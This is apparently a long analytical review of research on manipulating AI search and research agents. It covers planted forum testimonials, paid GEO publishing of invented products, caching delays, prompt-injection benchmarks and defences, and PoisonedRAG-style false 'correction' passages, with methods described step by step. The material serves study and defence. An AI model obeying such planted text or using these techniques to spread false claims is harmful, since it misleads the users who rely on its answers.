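Zhang and colleagues later ran a test on supplements with more varied questions. They took Reddit posts by people deciding whether to use particular compounds, mostly experimental peptides and drugs that some people take to try to live longer. A model rewrote the posts as 460 questions for a research agent. The planted text was a short testimonial from someone who had supposedly switched to a compound that doesn't exist.

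The text reached the agent for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%), and 46 reports (10%) mentioned the invented compound. Among exposed reports, the rate was 46.5%, close to the earlier results. The more varied questions therefore made the planted text less likely to reach the agent, but once it did, the agent mentioned the compound about as often as before. In the main test, general questions about supplements had produced almost no exposure, so the danger seems greatest for obscure compounds, where there is little formal evidence to compete with a forum comment. The 21.5% exposure rate may be higher than ordinary users would see, because questions that began as Reddit posts should match Reddit threads unusually well.

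One of these reports shows how a planted claim can seem more credible beside a real one. Before the attack, Co-STORM had reported that 19% of the people who reviewed a drug found it less effective. In the attacked report, the same sentence added that some of them had switched to the invented compound and got better results. The percentage came from a site with real reviews, but the claim about switching came from the planted comment.

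### Defences

The simplest defence is to stop reading user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites, including Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube, and ran all 176 questions through Co-STORM again. Blocking necessarily stops attacks through those sites, so they measured how it affected the agent's normal work. The agent used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its average quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 on a scale of 1 to 5, as rated by another language model.

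According to the abstract, blocking UGC degrades the reports, but a drop of 0.04 points is weak evidence for that. The researchers say their score mostly reflects how well the model writes and may miss the loss of first-hand experience. That seems right for a question about brunch in Detroit, where locals know things that official sources don't, but nobody has measured how large the loss is. A fixed blocklist also does not cover smaller forums or ordinary websites that an attacker has broken into.

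The researchers also tested whether software could detect planted text by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Some older attacks on RAG systems used odd, computer-optimised strings of words, which a filter can catch by discarding text with high perplexity. WARP's planted sentences are fluent and slightly easier to predict than real comments, so such a filter would discard genuine posts and keep the advertisements.

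An operator could reverse the filter to discard the most fluent text, but planted and genuine text are too similar in fluency for this to work well. The researchers used three detectors to compare 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 genuine ones of similar length. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random planted snippet as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best detector scored 0.675, even with its ranking set in the more accurate direction. To catch most of the planted comments, it would have to delete many genuine, well-written ones.

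A language model could instead judge each snippet. Zhang and colleagues estimated that checking only UGC would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and checking every page would add 33–61%. An operator could accept the extra calls, at least for UGC, but the model would still have to tell paid recommendations from sincere ones. Zhang told 404 Media that people do post about restaurants they like, and that a moderator can't forbid that just because a comment might mislead a language model.

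The last defence the researchers tried was checking the finished report for signs of manipulation. They compared each attacked report with a clean report on the same question and found an average similarity of 0.86 to 0.89, where 1 means identical. Clean reports on different questions from the same topic were less alike, at 0.72 to 0.80. The researchers conclude that this kind of check doesn't work.

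That comparison favors their conclusion. Two reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different questions, with or without an attack. A fairer baseline would be two clean reports on the same question, which would show how much the agent's writing varies without an attack. The conclusion is probably still right, because the attack often changes only a sentence or two, and an operator would rarely have a clean report to compare against. But the test doesn't rule out more specific checks, such as looking for a restaurant that appears in only one source.

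### Newer models and commercial agents

GPT-4o-mini does not represent the best current models well. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models on search results that included fabricated pages. The models recommended the attacker's choice between 0.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 31.4% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the time. GPT-5.4-mini, a later small model from OpenAI, did so 0.8% of the time.

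These figures are most comparable to WARP's mention rates among exposed reports, since neither measures whether a search would find the text. But a recommendation is a stricter measure than a mention, and the newer study asked about health, finance, law and consumer technology, where models may have more to check a claim against than for restaurants. A newer model might well resist WARP better, though the large gap between Claude and Gemini suggests that resistance depends on the specific model, not just its age.

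Zhang and colleagues did not attack any commercial agent because they couldn't intercept its search results. Instead, they ran the 176 questions through OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research and examined the sources the reports cited. UGC made up 12.1% of Gemini's citations (623 of 5,157) and 0.4% of OpenAI's (3 of 748). Gemini cited 102 UGC pages for more than one question on the same topic, while OpenAI cited none.

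Gemini therefore looks much more exposed than OpenAI's agent. Part of the gap in the raw counts comes from Gemini's longer reports, which cited about 29 pages per question compared with OpenAI's 4, but that doesn't explain the difference in percentages. Not every recurring page is a good target, though. Gemini's most frequent one was a YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity. Strangers can add text there only through comments, which may never reach the model.

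OpenAI's 0.4% is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because it covers only cited pages. An agent could find a name in a Reddit comment, look it up elsewhere, and never cite the comment. That second search might expose an invented restaurant with no other pages, but a real business could easily have a website that seems to confirm the comment.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) comes closer to an attack on a commercial product. Its experiments introduced one misleading document into the research process of several agents, including Gemini Deep Research. The share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion rose from 0% to an average of 54.7% across Gemini and two open agents. This suggests that commercial agents can repeat planted claims as true. But the test assumes that the agent receives the document, so it doesn't show how often agents would find a comment at the bottom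 of a thread. Measuring that requires publishing text on the live web.

### Moderation on Reddit

GeoStorm also assumes that the comment stays up. Reddit's volunteer moderators and automated systems remove a lot of promotion, and the researchers did not measure how long their text would last.

The paper appeared on 22 May 2026, according to Search Engine Land. Later that month, the moderators of r/biohackers, a large subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, restricted discussion of peptides and hormone replacement therapy to weekly threads, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). In a later version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues write that some subreddits noticed similar attacks after the first draft became public and had to change their moderation.

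The paper probably did not cause the change, although the timing fits. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators blamed companies that were already using the subreddit to influence AI search, as well as a surge of interest in peptides. One moderator told reporters that agencies start broad, popular discussions and then slip brand names into them. Some first post about unrelated subjects so that the account looks like an ordinary member's. The moderators mostly rely on recognising patterns, and they worry about punishing innocent people.

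Reddit had begun to act before the paper came out. In March 2026 it announced labels for permitted bots and human verification for accounts that behave suspiciously, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). In July, it said its automated systems had caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter, and that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20% in a year. These figures, from The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), cover spam in general, so they don't show what share of planted recommendations Reddit misses.

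*Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) describes how Reddit removed all four communities that the GEO company OtterlyAI had built for a 60-day experiment. Before the removal, the 240 posts in them had earned 474 citations from AI systems. The company had also faked engagement across whole communities, which is much easier to notice than one sentence in somebody else's thread.

Other marketers accept removals as routine. Shanzila Ahmed, whose agency places content on Reddit for brands, told reporters that ChatGPT had cited some of its posts within a day, and that Reddit had since taken some of them down. She keeps posting so that there is always something new to cite. The r/biohackers rule may slow that down, but it leaves older threads in place, and a WARP attacker would want the ones that already rank well and still accept comments.

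## Publishing new pages and waiting for AI search to cite them

Zhang and colleagues used software to insert planted text into search results, so their tests could not show how a live service treats a new post. Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published real posts from ordinary accounts, then asked ten AI search services about them. Their attacker publishes a new page on a site that AI search already cites, rather than adding a sentence to someone else's popular thread, and then waits for AI search to cite the page.

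The posts made ordinary claims and gave the model no instructions, so a filter for commands would have let them through.

### Which sites the services cite

To decide where to publish, the researchers checked which sites each service cites. In March 2026, they asked each service 120 questions, about half in Chinese and half in English. The questions covered product recommendations, technical details, news and matters of opinion in equal numbers. The ten services were ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity, Grok and six Chinese services: Doubao (owned by ByteDance), Wenxin (Baidu), Yuanbao (Tencent), Qwen (Alibaba), Kimi and DeepSeek.

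The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. Grok produced more than a third of the citations, averaging 52 per question, while Qwen averaged fewer than seven, so the totals mostly reflect the services that cite a lot.

Each service concentrated its citations on a few sites, with its 20 most-cited domains receiving between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Wenxin) of the total. Baidu's own publishing platform, Baijiahao, received 20.0% of Wenxin's citations. Baidu's sites together received 24.4%, nearly 14 times their share on the other services, and Doubao's citations were skewed almost as strongly toward ByteDance's sites. ChatGPT spread its citations more widely, and its top source, Wikipedia, received only 3.2%.

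Citations were also more concentrated in product recommendations, where the top 20 domains received a median of 46.8% of a service's citations, compared with 30.7% in news. This helps someone promoting a product, because fewer sites account for more of the citations.

The favorites differ between services, though. The researchers compared the top-20 lists using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of domains two lists share by the number of distinct domains across the two. The average was 0.201, so two typical lists share about seven domains. Google and Grok were unusually alike, sharing eight of their top ten, and Reddit came first on both. All ten services cited one Chinese shopping site, SMZDM. An attacker who wants to reach several services would look for sites like that one, or publish in several places.

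On average, 12.7 of a service's top 20 domains let ordinary users publish. This figure overstates how much of the cited content ordinary users write, because it counts domains rather than cited pages. A citation to YouTube, for example, may lead to a broadcaster's video.

### How easily a new account can post

In April 2026, the team tested 22 publishing platforms, 14 of them Chinese. They tried to open three accounts on each and publish up to 20 harmless posts per account.

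Fifteen platforms had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. Eighteen platforms published posts within minutes or with no visible delay. Medium, a blogging site, asked for an email address and allowed two posts a day. The team did not reach a posting limit on GitHub or LinkedIn.

Some heavily cited sites were harder to publish on. Reddit, which four of the services cited 572 times in total, lets anyone register with an email address, but many communities require karma, the points that other users award, and new accounts have none. Toutiao, the source Doubao cited most, requires at least 1,000 followers. Yahoo accepts articles only from partner media. Old accounts with good records are therefore worth money, which helps explain why GEO vendors keep a stock of them.

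### Tracing a post with invented markers

If an AI answer repeats a claim after someone publishes it, the claim may still have come from another page. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by putting markers in their posts, which were names, phrases or numbers that existed nowhere else. One set of posts described the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a spacecraft technique the team had made up, along with an institute that had supposedly tested it and a result of 94.7%. If 94.7% later appears in an answer about the protocol, it almost certainly came from the posts.

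The method works only if the markers were absent beforehand. For invented topics, the team put questions to all ten services before publishing and calculated

prior knowledge density = number of services that gave a substantive answer about the topic ÷ 10

The team required the share of services that knew anything about the topic to be below 0.05. With ten services, the smallest share above zero is 0.1, so in practice a topic qualified only if none of them knew anything about it. For subjects that people already discuss, the team ran the same check on the markers alone. It also searched the ordinary web for the markers.

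After publication, the team measured the citation rate and a marker rate, which is the share of all answers whose text contains at least one of the invented details used as markers. An answer that repeats a marker while doubting it still counts toward the marker rate. The researchers say that neither rate measures accuracy or persuasion.

The list of markers may be flawed because it includes the protocol's own name, which a user would normally include in the question. Counting every answer that repeated the name would have made the marker rate far too high, but the team says it counted only markers it could trace to a post. The results support this, because Perplexity cited the posts about the protocol many times and still had a marker rate of zero.

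Outsiders can't see which pages a service retrieved, so these rates don't distinguish posts the search never found from posts the model didn't use.

### A concept, an opinion and a product

The three topics in the main experiment were the invented protocol, an invented ergonomic keyboard with made-up test results, and a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The posts added a made-up report with its own statistics to that debate.

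The team published 27 articles, one per topic on each of nine platforms. It had chosen the platforms by finding the source each AI service cited most among those where the team could publish. It then asked every service five questions per topic each day for a week and collected 1,004 answers.

Eight of the ten services cited an article about the protocol within seven days. Only three cited the articles on the programming debate, and three cited those on the keyboard. Qwen cited articles on these two topics but not on the protocol, and DeepSeek cited none of the articles.

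The paper reports two sets of rates that are easy to confuse. Across all 1,004 answers, the citation rate was 17.5% and the marker rate was 7.5%. The rates for single topics are much higher because they include only answers from the day a service first cited an article on that topic, and exclude services that never cited one. The researchers did this to separate a service's behavior from the time it takes to find a new page.

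The whole-week and per-topic citation rates count the same 176 answers but use different denominators. The whole-week rate divides them by 1,004, which gives 17.5%. The denominators for the three topics add up to 375, which would give an overall rate of 46.9%. Much of the gap between the protocol's 62.9% and the whole-week 17.5% comes from this change of denominator, so the two figures don't show that the protocol did three and a half times as well as average.

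The paper doesn't give whole-week rates by topic, but a rough estimate is possible if each topic accounts for a third of the answers.

| Topic | Services citing it | Citation rate after first citation | Marker rate after first citation | Citation rate, whole week (estimate) | Marker rate, whole week (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% | 39% | 20% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% | 5% | 1% |
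| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% | 9% | 1% |

The whole-week estimates are closer to what a publisher would get from a new post in its first week. Roughly one answer in five repeated a made-up detail about a concept that nobody else has written about, compared with about one in a hundred for the debate and the keyboard.

The weak result for the keyboard is surprising, since the keyboard was as fictitious as the protocol. The likely reason is that the keyboard posts had to compete with many real keyboard reviews, whereas the protocol posts were the only pages on their subject. Liu and colleagues don't claim to have isolated this cause, because the topics also differed in novelty and in the kind of question asked.

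Services varied just as much. After first citing an article on the protocol, Grok cited one in 93.7% of its answers and repeated a marker in 53.3%. Doubao repeated a marker most often, in 65.7% of answers. Google cited an article in 45.5% of answers but repeated a marker in only 6.1%, while ChatGPT cited one in 35.0% and repeated a marker in 10.0%. Perplexity cited one in 37.1% and never repeated a marker. Citation rates alone would make Google and Perplexity look much easier to influence than they were.

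Some of these figures come from very small samples. Yuanbao's 100% citation rate is based on five answers, all to questions from a single day. The marker appeared in two of ChatGPT's 20 answers. The paper gives a confidence interval of 2.8–30.1% for that rate, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats repeated questions about one topic as independent. Seven of the nine publishing platforms were also Chinese, so the results are weaker evidence about people who search in English.

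### Ten more invented topics

The team then repeated the test with ten made-up everyday topics, including a snack shop, a toy, a television show and a bookstore. It published one post about each on Sohu (a Chinese news and publishing site), YouTube and CSDN (a Chinese site for programmers), and asked each service three questions per topic every day for a week.

Over the whole week, 32.4% of the 2,100 answers cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker. The corresponding whole-week rates in the main experiment were 17.5% and 7.5%. All ten topics were invented this time, while the main experiment included a real debate, and the team used the three platforms that had worked best before. The increase therefore doesn't mean that the services had become easier to influence.

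Nine of the ten topics appeared in at least one answer. An invented photography project had the highest marker rate, at 56.2%, followed by the snack shop, at 47.6%. No service cited the tenth topic, a scented storage box. The services seem to have misread or rewritten its name, so they never searched for the posts.

DeepSeek again cited nothing. Perplexity, which had repeated no markers in the main experiment, was among the services that cited the most topics.

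In tests like these, the user already knows the name. A question about an invented bookstore leads the search to the only pages that mention it. Sol Azteca was a harder test, because the user asked for Mexican restaurants in general and the invented name had to compete with real ones. The bookstore test is most like looking up an obscure company when the company wrote everything available about itself. AI search may be very vulnerable in that case, but a high rate there doesn't mean that a stranger could put a product at the top of a general recommendation.

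Liu and colleagues do not claim that a publisher can reliably manipulate arbitrary answers, rankings or recommendations. They avoided health, finance, politics and safety for ethical reasons, so the study has no results for the subjects where a false answer would do the most harm.

### Where to publish and how much

To measure how much the choice of site matters, the researchers wrote pairs of articles about five little-visited travel destinations. The articles in each pair had the same structure, length and timing but different markers. One went on a site that AI search cites often, and the other on a site that it cites rarely or never.

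In all five pairs, the article on the favored site appeared in an answer first. The team then kept adding articles to the other site to try to get one cited. The best of these other sites needed 20 articles. The worst, a self-hosted WordPress blog, had 40 and received no citation within a week.

The experiment supports the conclusion that a new blog is a poor way to reach AI search quickly, which agrees with the reasoning behind WARP. The evidence is weaker that one well-placed article is as effective as 20 badly placed ones, though the researchers come close to saying so in the abstract. They measured only when an article first appeared in any service's answers. Adding articles also takes time, during which a search engine may find the earlier ones. The researchers decline to give a general rate for converting badly placed articles into well-placed ones.

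Publishing more on a favored site may help, but the evidence is weaker. The team invented six pieces of military and medical-sounding equipment and gave them between 1 and 20 articles each on Sohu. It then asked all ten services five questions about each:

| Articles | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 24 | 61 | 65 | 80 | 98 | 128 |

A single article earned 24 citations, while 20 articles earned an average of 6.4 each. Publishing 20 times as many articles therefore brought only 5.3 times as many citations.

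Even this may exaggerate the benefit of publishing more articles. One answer can cite several articles, so the number of citations can rise without any more answers containing the planted claim. Each quantity of articles was also about a different invented product and published at a different time, and some product names may have been easier to find. Results also differed between services. Grok's citations rose with each increase in the number of articles, Google cited only the products with the fewest articles, and ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of them.

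### A purchase for $14

Companies already sell this kind of publishing. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers of GEO services, eight for the Chinese market and five for the English-speaking market. The English-language providers advertised entry prices from $29 to $2,500 a month. Most of the 13 offered to monitor AI answers and write content. The paper's table lists six, all Chinese, that also advertised posting across several sites, but its text gives the number as three.

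The team bought one service to see whether it worked. The team invented a medical imaging technique called PedoSAT, with its own abbreviations and statistics, and checked that neither the ten AI services nor three ordinary search engines had any information about it. Posing as scientists who wanted attention for a new publication, they paid a vendor $14.

Payment went through at 18:16, and by 18:44 the vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese platforms. AI search often cites four of them, including Toutiao, where the researchers could not have posted from a new account. At 19:44, Doubao's answer to a question about PedoSAT cited one of the posts on Sohu and contained the markers.

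The vendor's accounts had posted before about unrelated commercial subjects. The researchers suggest that sudden changes of topic, near-identical posts on several sites and closely grouped posting times could help a platform find such campaigns. They haven't tested how many campaigns these signals would catch or how many innocent accounts they would flag.

The purchase shows that the whole chain can work cheaply and within about an hour and a half of payment, but not how often it works, because the test covered only one vendor, one topic and one verified citation. The topic was again a name that nobody else had used. The researchers also warn against assuming that a cited forum post is paid promotion, since the page alone rarely reveals who paid for it.

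### When the publisher deletes the posts

The team continued its main experiment after the first week to see what happens when planted text disappears. It asked the same questions every day for 15 days and deleted all 27 articles after asking the questions on day 11.

Citations fell after the articles were deleted but did not stop. Doubao was still citing the articles about the protocol on days 12 to 15, and several other services kept citing deleted articles at a low level. Citations of the articles on the programming debate had stopped by day 12. Qwen stopped citing the keyboard articles, but Yuanbao and Doubao cited them after the deletion.

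The test ended four days after the deletion, so it doesn't show when the last traces would have disappeared. The researchers suggest that the services were using stored copies of the pages or outdated search indexes, but they couldn't tell which.

Moderation may come too late to keep a planted post out of AI answers even if a forum removes it within a day, since Doubao cited the first articles on the day after publication. The removal may then take days to have its full effect. Planted text left over from one experiment can also affect a later one, which complicates any test of a fix.

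### Stored copies of pages that have changed

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, examined how AI services store the pages they read. They put a unique code on each page of their own websites and asked the services to read it back. Because they could see every request to their sites, they knew whether an answer came from a new visit or a stored copy. They tested developer interfaces (APIs) from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, as well as consumer apps, between September and November 2026.

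The OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI APIs used a page fetched for one customer to answer another customer's question. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat shared pages between users in every trial, and Grok did so in two out of three. Gemini reused pages only for the same user. DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again each time.

The researchers tested how long services keep using an old version of a page by changing the page after a service had read it, then asking about it again. OpenAI began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes. Anthropic and xAI gave outdated answers for a day or more.

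Even when OpenAI's service fetched the new version of a page, about 60% of its answers still quoted the old one. A visit in a website's log therefore doesn't prove that the user saw content from the current page. The service may answer from a stored copy and use the new visit only to refresh that copy for the next question, but the researchers can't confirm this from outside.

Real websites showed similar delays. The team repeatedly asked the AI systems for numbers that only increase, such as the length of a cryptocurrency's transaction record, and compared the answers with the live values. Google's answers were typically almost current, while OpenAI's were about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. In a separate test of 90 frequently updated homepages, 7% of Anthropic's answers came from copies more than a week old.

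A website can ask other software not to keep copies of a page by sending a Cache-Control header with it. OpenAI and xAI ignored every version of the header that Chen and colleagues tried. Anthropic began to respect the strictest version, "no-store", on the test sites in mid-October 2026, but still used an old copy of a government page that was also sent with "no-store".

After a moderator deletes a planted comment from a forum thread, a service that read the thread shortly before may keep the comment in its stored copy and use it to answer other people. If the service handles the forum as it handled the test pages, the comment could remain available for half an hour or for more than a day. The same delay applies when a publisher corrects a false statement.

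Shared copies could also prolong the effect of a brief edit. If someone adds a false claim to a Wikipedia article and an editor removes it ten minutes later, few human readers will see it. But if an AI service fetches the article during that time, it could supply the false version to many users from that one visit. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, though it follows from the sharing and the delays they measured.

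They tested pages that changed and broken pages that came back, but not working pages that were deleted, so their results are less direct evidence about deletion. A service that reuses its copy without contacting the website can't detect that the page is gone, so old copies probably stay in use after deletion too. They also gave each service the page's address, whereas a normal search must first find the page. A search index that still lists a deleted post adds to the delay before the deletion takes effect.

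Stored copies may therefore explain only part of what happened after the 27 articles disappeared. The later study did not include Doubao, which kept citing the articles for at least four days. For OpenAI, a stored copy that lasts about half an hour would not keep a deleted article in answers for days, but an outdated index could.

After the researchers repaired a page that had returned an error, Anthropic's service kept reporting it as broken for as long as they checked, up to about 11 hours. If a site goes offline while its owner removes planted text, the site and any correction on it could stay missing from some answers after it returns.

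Developers who use Anthropic's API can see when it fetched a page and can ask for a new copy. The researchers found neither option for OpenAI or xAI, and none of the services tells ordinary users how old its copy of a page is.

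## How a model treats planted text once it has been retrieved

Perplexity often cited the Fudan team's posts about the Cactus Gravity Protocol but never repeated any details from them, while Grok frequently did. Both services had retrieved the posts, so the difference probably arose when a model turned the retrieved text into an answer.

How a model treats retrieved planted text depends partly on whether the text contains an instruction or a claim. Developers have made models much better at ignoring instructions in web pages. Claims are harder to handle because a search system is meant to pass on claims from web pages.

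### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a RAG system merges the user's question and the retrieved passages into one prompt before the model runs. Labels can show where the question ends and a web page begins, but the labels are tokens too. An ordinary program can keep commands separate from data, so that a customer's name never runs as code, but a language model has to infer the difference. A sentence on a web page can have the same wording as a request from the user.

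Google had this problem in May 2026 without any attacker. People who searched for "disregard" got an AI overview that read "Understood. Message disregarded" instead of a definition, according to MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026). Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) reported similar errors for "ignore" and "remember". Google told the outlet that the overviews were misinterpreting "some action-related queries" and that it would release a fix soon. Its head of search later confirmed that the system had treated "ignore" as a command, according to MediaPost's *The Word That Broke Google AI Overviews, Literally* (2026). Whole phrases still caused trouble in June. Mehta's *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (2026) described a user who searched for "you mean a lot to me" and got a reply that seemed to flirt.

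The incident shows how easily a model can mistake a search term for a command, even when the term is one word long. It doesn't show that the overviews could have followed commands on a web page, because these words came from the search box, where a user is entitled to give commands. Web pages are easier to handle in one respect, since their source is known and nothing on them should count as a command.

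### Training a model to disregard orders in documents

In training, developers give the model a task and a document that contains a conflicting instruction, then reward the answer the model would have given without that instruction. After many such examples, the model relies more on where a sentence came from and less on how commanding it sounds.

One version of this idea fine-tunes a model to separate instructions from data, and another marks one kind of text with special tokens. A third, the instruction hierarchy, trains the model to rank instructions by source, so that a user's instructions take priority over a web page's.

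The training works best if the examples include attacks that the model doesn't already resist. For its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI trained a language model by trial and error to search for successful injections, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*. ITPro reported that OpenAI then gave the browser a new model that it had trained against such attacks, and set up a process for finding and fixing further flaws quickly.

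Training a model to ignore planted instructions has a clear target, because the right answer is the same with or without them. It is less clear what to aim for with false claims, because an answer about restaurants in Austin, for example, should change when the retrieved pages change. A developer would have to teach the model to discount bad evidence while still using good evidence, and someone would first have to decide which evidence is bad.

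### Early instruction attacks on AI search

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) of ETH Zurich ran some of the first controlled tests on commercial AI search, using 50 web pages they set up on their own domain for invented cameras, books and news outlets. Their paper, *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, studies what they call preference manipulation attacks, in which text on a page leads a model to favor the attacker's option over its competitors.

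In one test, researchers asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search, to choose between cameras they had invented and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time and the real ones 57.9%. When the researchers added a planted instruction to an invented camera's page, its rate rose to 59.4%. The rate for real cameras stayed at 57.9%, which is possible because one answer can recommend several products. When all the cameras were invented, the attack did displace a rival, and the attacker's camera became 2.5 times as likely to be recommended as a comparable one.

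The questions named the researchers' domain because an ordinary search would not have found such new pages, so these rates describe what happens after a model has retrieved the planted text. Another test did not need this help. The researchers put an instruction in a footnote on their lab's GitHub page, which already ranked among the top five results for the lab's domain name. The footnote presented GitHub as the only reliable source about the lab. Bing Copilot, GPT-4o and Perplexity were all susceptible, and Bing and Perplexity often did not cite the lab's main website.

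An instruction on one page could also promote a different page. On Bing this worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95–100% for an instruction on the promoted page itself. The instruction worked best when it was on the last page the model read, whereas Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT was most likely to cite the first. In four out of five successful cases the answer didn't mention the page with the instruction, so a reader who checked the sources would have found nothing odd.

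The researchers also let several sellers attack at once. Each seller did better by attacking than by holding back, but when there were enough attacks, all of them lost recommendations. Claude 3 Opus, tested through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when given several competing instructions.

In December 2024, the Guardian ran a simpler test on ChatGPT's search feature, which was then available only to paying customers. The newspaper used a fake page of camera reviews, according to heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*. Without any hidden instruction on the page, ChatGPT's assessment of the camera matched the fake reviews. When the page included a hidden instruction to assess the camera positively, ChatGPT did so even though the reviews were negative.

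The ETH researchers reported their results to Microsoft in March 2024. Microsoft then added protections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could now reproduce their exact figures. The models have changed even more since then.

### Injection results in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes an outside test by Gray Swan, which collected attacks from its public competitions and kept 1,804 that had worked well across different models. The rates below are the chances that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

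| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not given | not given | 9.2% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest model from another developer. For most of the others, the rate after 15 attempts was between 24% and 53%.

Opus 5's 4.8% is more than twice the 2.0% that The Decoder reported when the model came out. The difference probably comes mostly from changes to Gray Swan's test, which had since gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

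None of these results measure AI search directly. The 37 scenarios cover coding, using software tools and operating a computer through its screen. An attack succeeds if the model does something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or spending money without permission. A model may resist an order to send someone's files to an outsider more firmly than an order to praise a camera, so planted recommendations could succeed more often.

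An attacker that trains on the test does far better. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same 40. Its attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 56.9% of the time without the safeguards that look for injections and 12.8% of the time with them. Anthropic considers this attacker much better placed than a real one. In the test without those safeguards, a separate safety filter sent about 64% of the requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were among those requests. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. Anyone testing a product therefore needs to know which model wrote the answer.

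Anthropic's browser tests are closer to AI search because the model reads web pages. Anthropic developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models, where they still succeeded in some cases when there were no extra safeguards. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded in the browser tests Anthropic published for Opus 5.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate against attacks typed directly into the chat, but a higher one against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. Planted web text belongs to the second group. Gray Swan measured the 9.2% shown for Google in the table, and a competitor published it. All three companies now have newer models.

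Progress has also been uneven. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable setbacks. Still, a model that follows one planted instruction in a thousand is far less vulnerable than Bing Copilot was in 2024, even allowing for the different tests.

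The injection figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Gray Swan all count obeyed instructions. Anthropic, for example, defines robustness by how often an attacker gets the model to follow one. None of the figures measures whether a model repeats a false claim that comes without an instruction, so a model could score 0% and still recommend Sol Azteca to everyone who asks about Austin.

### Between an order and a claim

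The two kinds of planted text are not always easy to separate. On Bing, Nestaas and colleagues found that explicit orders worked best, but greeting the model by name and praising the product was sometimes enough. In a related test, models chose between plugins (outside services such as a news feed). Ordinary praise in a plugin's description made little difference, but wildly exaggerated claims worked without any order.

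The wording of the user's question mattered too. When the planted text echoed it, Bing mentioned only the attacker's camera in 36% of answers, compared with 0–9% otherwise. But matching a page to what people search for is also standard advice for honest websites, so a shop that truthfully describes its phones as cheap will sound much like one that is lying.

Nestaas and colleagues concluded that a successful defence against prompt injection might not stop preference manipulation. Their evidence for this is weaker than for their other findings, since the attacks that contained no instructions worked mainly on plugins. Research on content poisoning gives stronger evidence.

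### What a false claim needs to succeed

PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues described in 2024, set the pattern for much of this research. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds text to the collection that a RAG system searches. Mu and colleagues explain that the search must retrieve this text for the chosen question, and the text must then lead the model to the chosen answer.

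In symbols, let Q be the question, A the false answer, T the planted passage and D the collection before the attack. Let E be the k passages that the search ranks highest after the attacker adds T. The conditions are

retrieval: T is in E, where E = the top k passages for Q in D ∪ {T}

generation: LLM(Q, E) = A

Suppose someone asks who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The answer is Greg Wise, but an attacker wants the system to name Hugh Grant, who was also in the film. The planted text must be retrieved and must also change the answer. A passage that merely repeats the question would be easy to retrieve but wouldn't change the answer, while a persuasive essay on film archives might change it but might never be retrieved. PoisonedRAG handles the two conditions separately, joining text that matches the question to text that supports the false answer. It can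 also plant several such texts for one question, so that they make up more of the k passages retrieved.

An ordinary web publisher can seldom arrange that for every question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) therefore allowed only one planted passage per question. The passage presents the false answer as a correction. It acknowledges the old answer, gives a made-up reason why experts have abandoned it, and attributes the new answer to several authorities. In the Willoughby example, newly found studio contracts have supposedly revealed a long-standing error in the cast lists.

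A model that remembers Greg Wise, or finds his name in a genuine passage, would normally have a reason to doubt a passage about Hugh Grant. This form of planted passage already includes an explanation for the disagreement. Lu and colleagues did not isolate this effect, though, and they don't claim to know why the models accepted the false answers.

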